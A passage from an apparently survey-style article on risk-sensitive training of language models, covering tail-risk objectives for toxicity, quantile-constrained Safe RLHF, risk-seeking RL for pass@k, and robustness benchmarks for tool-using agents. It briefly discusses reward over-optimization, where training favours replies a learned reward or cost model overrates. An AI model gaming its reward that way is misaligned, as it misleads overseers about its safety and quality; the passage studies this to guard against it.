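| Film reviews | GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Film reviews | GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 |
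| Jigsaw comments | GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The first comparison is uncertain because the scores varied by about 0.4 to 0.5 between training runs, and GPT-J had only one run. Perplexity, which here measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary positive reviews, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2 and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J.

When Chaudhary and colleagues made training more risk-averse by reducing $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2, the average score for film reviews rose from 1.57 to 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 48.6. Easy prompts probably scored well already, so most of the possible improvement was on the hard ones.

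These tail scores measure how a model handles hard prompts, so they are a poor measure of how often it happens to write something toxic after a harmless one. A high score also doesn't guarantee a sensible reply. When one review called a film awful and its plot stupid, the risk-averse model continued that the acting "was fantastic", which got a good sentiment score but contradicted the rest of the review.

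A developer who wants a different level of caution must retrain a model that was trained for a single risk level. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the risk level adjustable when the model is in use, so a medical service could choose more caution than a fiction writer. Godbout and Durand's result that one policy can't serve every risk level doesn't rule this out, because a language model could be told the original risk level throughout.

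### Limits on the distribution of harm

Safe RLHF, introduced in 2023, trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, then maximizes the average reward subject to a limit on the average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that this method can't guarantee how likely the finished model is to satisfy the limit, and adds a statistical test that can. Even with that guarantee, a model can satisfy the limit and still give a few terrible replies, because many harmless ones can offset them in the average.

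Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on the average with a comparison between two cost distributions. Let $Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)$ be the cost at quantile $q$ for the original model and $Q_\pi(q)$ the cost for the new one. The constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)^+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the required improvement. Equal weights $w(q)$ count every quantile alike, while CVaR weights count only the highest costs.

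The constraint includes improvements but leaves out quantiles where the new model is worse. With equal weights and $\kappa=10$, a model could lower the cost of nine-tenths of its replies by 20, raise the cost of the worst tenth by 100, and still pass. Chittepu and colleagues report that such increases usually shrink towards zero by the end of training.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each set of weights. The cost model classified 55% of replies as safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. The next table compares four versions of the new method with Safe RLHF. Positive numbers are improvements, on an arbitrary scale. The last column uses each version's own weights, so its rows aren't comparable with each other.

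| Weights | Replies judged safe | Change in average cost | Change in weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 97% | −12.5 | +56.6 |
| Exponential | 96% | +8.2 | +22.2 |
| Equal | 92% | +7.9 | +7.9 |
| VaR | 88% | −66.1 | −3.0 |

CVaR weights improved the tail of the cost distribution but worsened the average, and they made replies less helpful than those from Safe RLHF. Exponential weights, which rise smoothly towards the highest costs, improved the tail and kept helpfulness about the same. Their improvement in average cost was smaller than the variation between runs. VaR weights did worst, probably because they concentrate on a single quantile.

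Chittepu and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for scoring replies, so some of the apparent safety could be over-optimization. To check, they used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, which they hadn't used in training. GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of cases, more harmful in 24.9%, and equal in the rest. That difference is too small to be convincing given the variation between runs. The exponential version did better, with 28.0% of cases rated less harmful and 19.9% more harmful.

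### When it pays to seek risk

In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check an answer. A wrong attempt then wastes little more than computing time, and one correct attempt may be enough. Researchers measure success in this setting with pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never solves the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first model has the higher average success rate, 50% against 40%. But with ten attempts at each problem, the first model still solves one of the two, while the second has about a 99% chance of solving each. Training for the average favours the first model, and such training often makes a model repeat the few approaches that already work.

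*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) counters this with an objective that lies between the average reward and the highest. For each problem, an exponential objective of this kind has the form

$$\frac1b\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{br}\big],\qquad b>0,$$

which is Hahami and colleagues' formula with the sign of the risk reversed. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, then at $b=2$ a small gain in success rate counts about seven times as much on a problem that the model almost never solves as on one it almost always solves. In mathematical reasoning tests, the method improved pass@$k$ significantly while keeping or improving the success rate of single attempts.

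*RiskPO* (2025) also aims to keep the model exploring, but describes its updates as risk-averse. The risk-seeking and risk-averse descriptions are compatible if they refer to different distributions. Seeking risk among attempts at one problem favours rare successes, while avoiding risk across many problems favours those the model does badly on, and both can direct training towards problems it hasn't mastered. RiskPO combines several questions into one training unit, which probably also helps with blindness to success, because a set of five questions can have from zero to five correct answers, whereas all wrong answers to one question have the same score.

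Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OrderGrad*, put caution and exploration into one method. It sorts the rewards of $k$ attempts from lowest to highest, $R_{(1)}\le\dots\le R_{(k)}$, and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}a_j R_{(j)}\Big].$$

Equal weights $a_j$ give the average, weights on the lowest ranks approximate CVaR, and weighting only the top rank rewards the best attempt. A larger $k$ approximates CVaR more closely but makes the gradient noisier.

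Parmas and colleagues trained models on mathematics by rewarding the best two of four attempts. This raised pass@256 by 9.2 percentage points on Qwen3-4B-Base and 2.2 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B compared with GRPO, a standard algorithm that trains for the average. Increasing the group from four attempts to six raised pass@256 further on Qwen3-4B-Base but made single attempts less accurate, so a user who reads only one answer might prefer a model trained with the smaller group.

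They also combined the two attitudes by rewarding correctness in the best two attempts and penalizing length only in the two longest. This eliminated extremely long answers with little loss of accuracy. Adding a length penalty to every attempt under GRPO made the model produce short, poor answers.

Seeking risk makes less sense when nobody can reliably check the answers. If a learned reward model scored several attempts and only the best score counted, training would favour the replies that the model overrates most. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) takes the cautious approach for models that work with both images and text. All correct answers earn the same reward, but wrong answers receive a penalty that depends on how hard they are for people to verify. The algorithm adjusts the penalty to keep these errors within a set limit, much as the Mars landing planner penalised failures.

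### Tool-using agents and deployed models

Transitions become uncertain again when a model uses outside tools, because a search may time out or a database may return the wrong record. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization to the training of such agents and provides a benchmark with 22 kinds of disturbance, each corresponding to a documented software problem or a published study. In one, a user's typing error leads the model to call a tool that doesn't exist. In another, two servers offer tools with the same name.

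To test recovery, *AgentRobustBench* replaces the result of the model's first tool call with a temporary error, such as a timeout. The model gets full credit if it tries again with the correct tool, and none if it gives up or repeats a wrong call.

Two later benchmarks measure how robust agents are. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) found, across 15,456 test cases, that agents that did well under normal conditions did much worse under disturbances, especially those that altered a tool's output. An agent's performance under each of two disturbances didn't reliably predict its performance under both at once. *AgentPerturb* (2026) covers longer professional tasks in areas such as banking and law, with missing, irrelevant or incorrect inputs. Neither benchmark tests whether worst-case training would make agents robust to these problems.

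It is unclear whether leading laboratories train the models they release with a worst-case or tail objective. Eisenstein and colleagues studied reward-model ensembles at Google, but their experiments used small research models.
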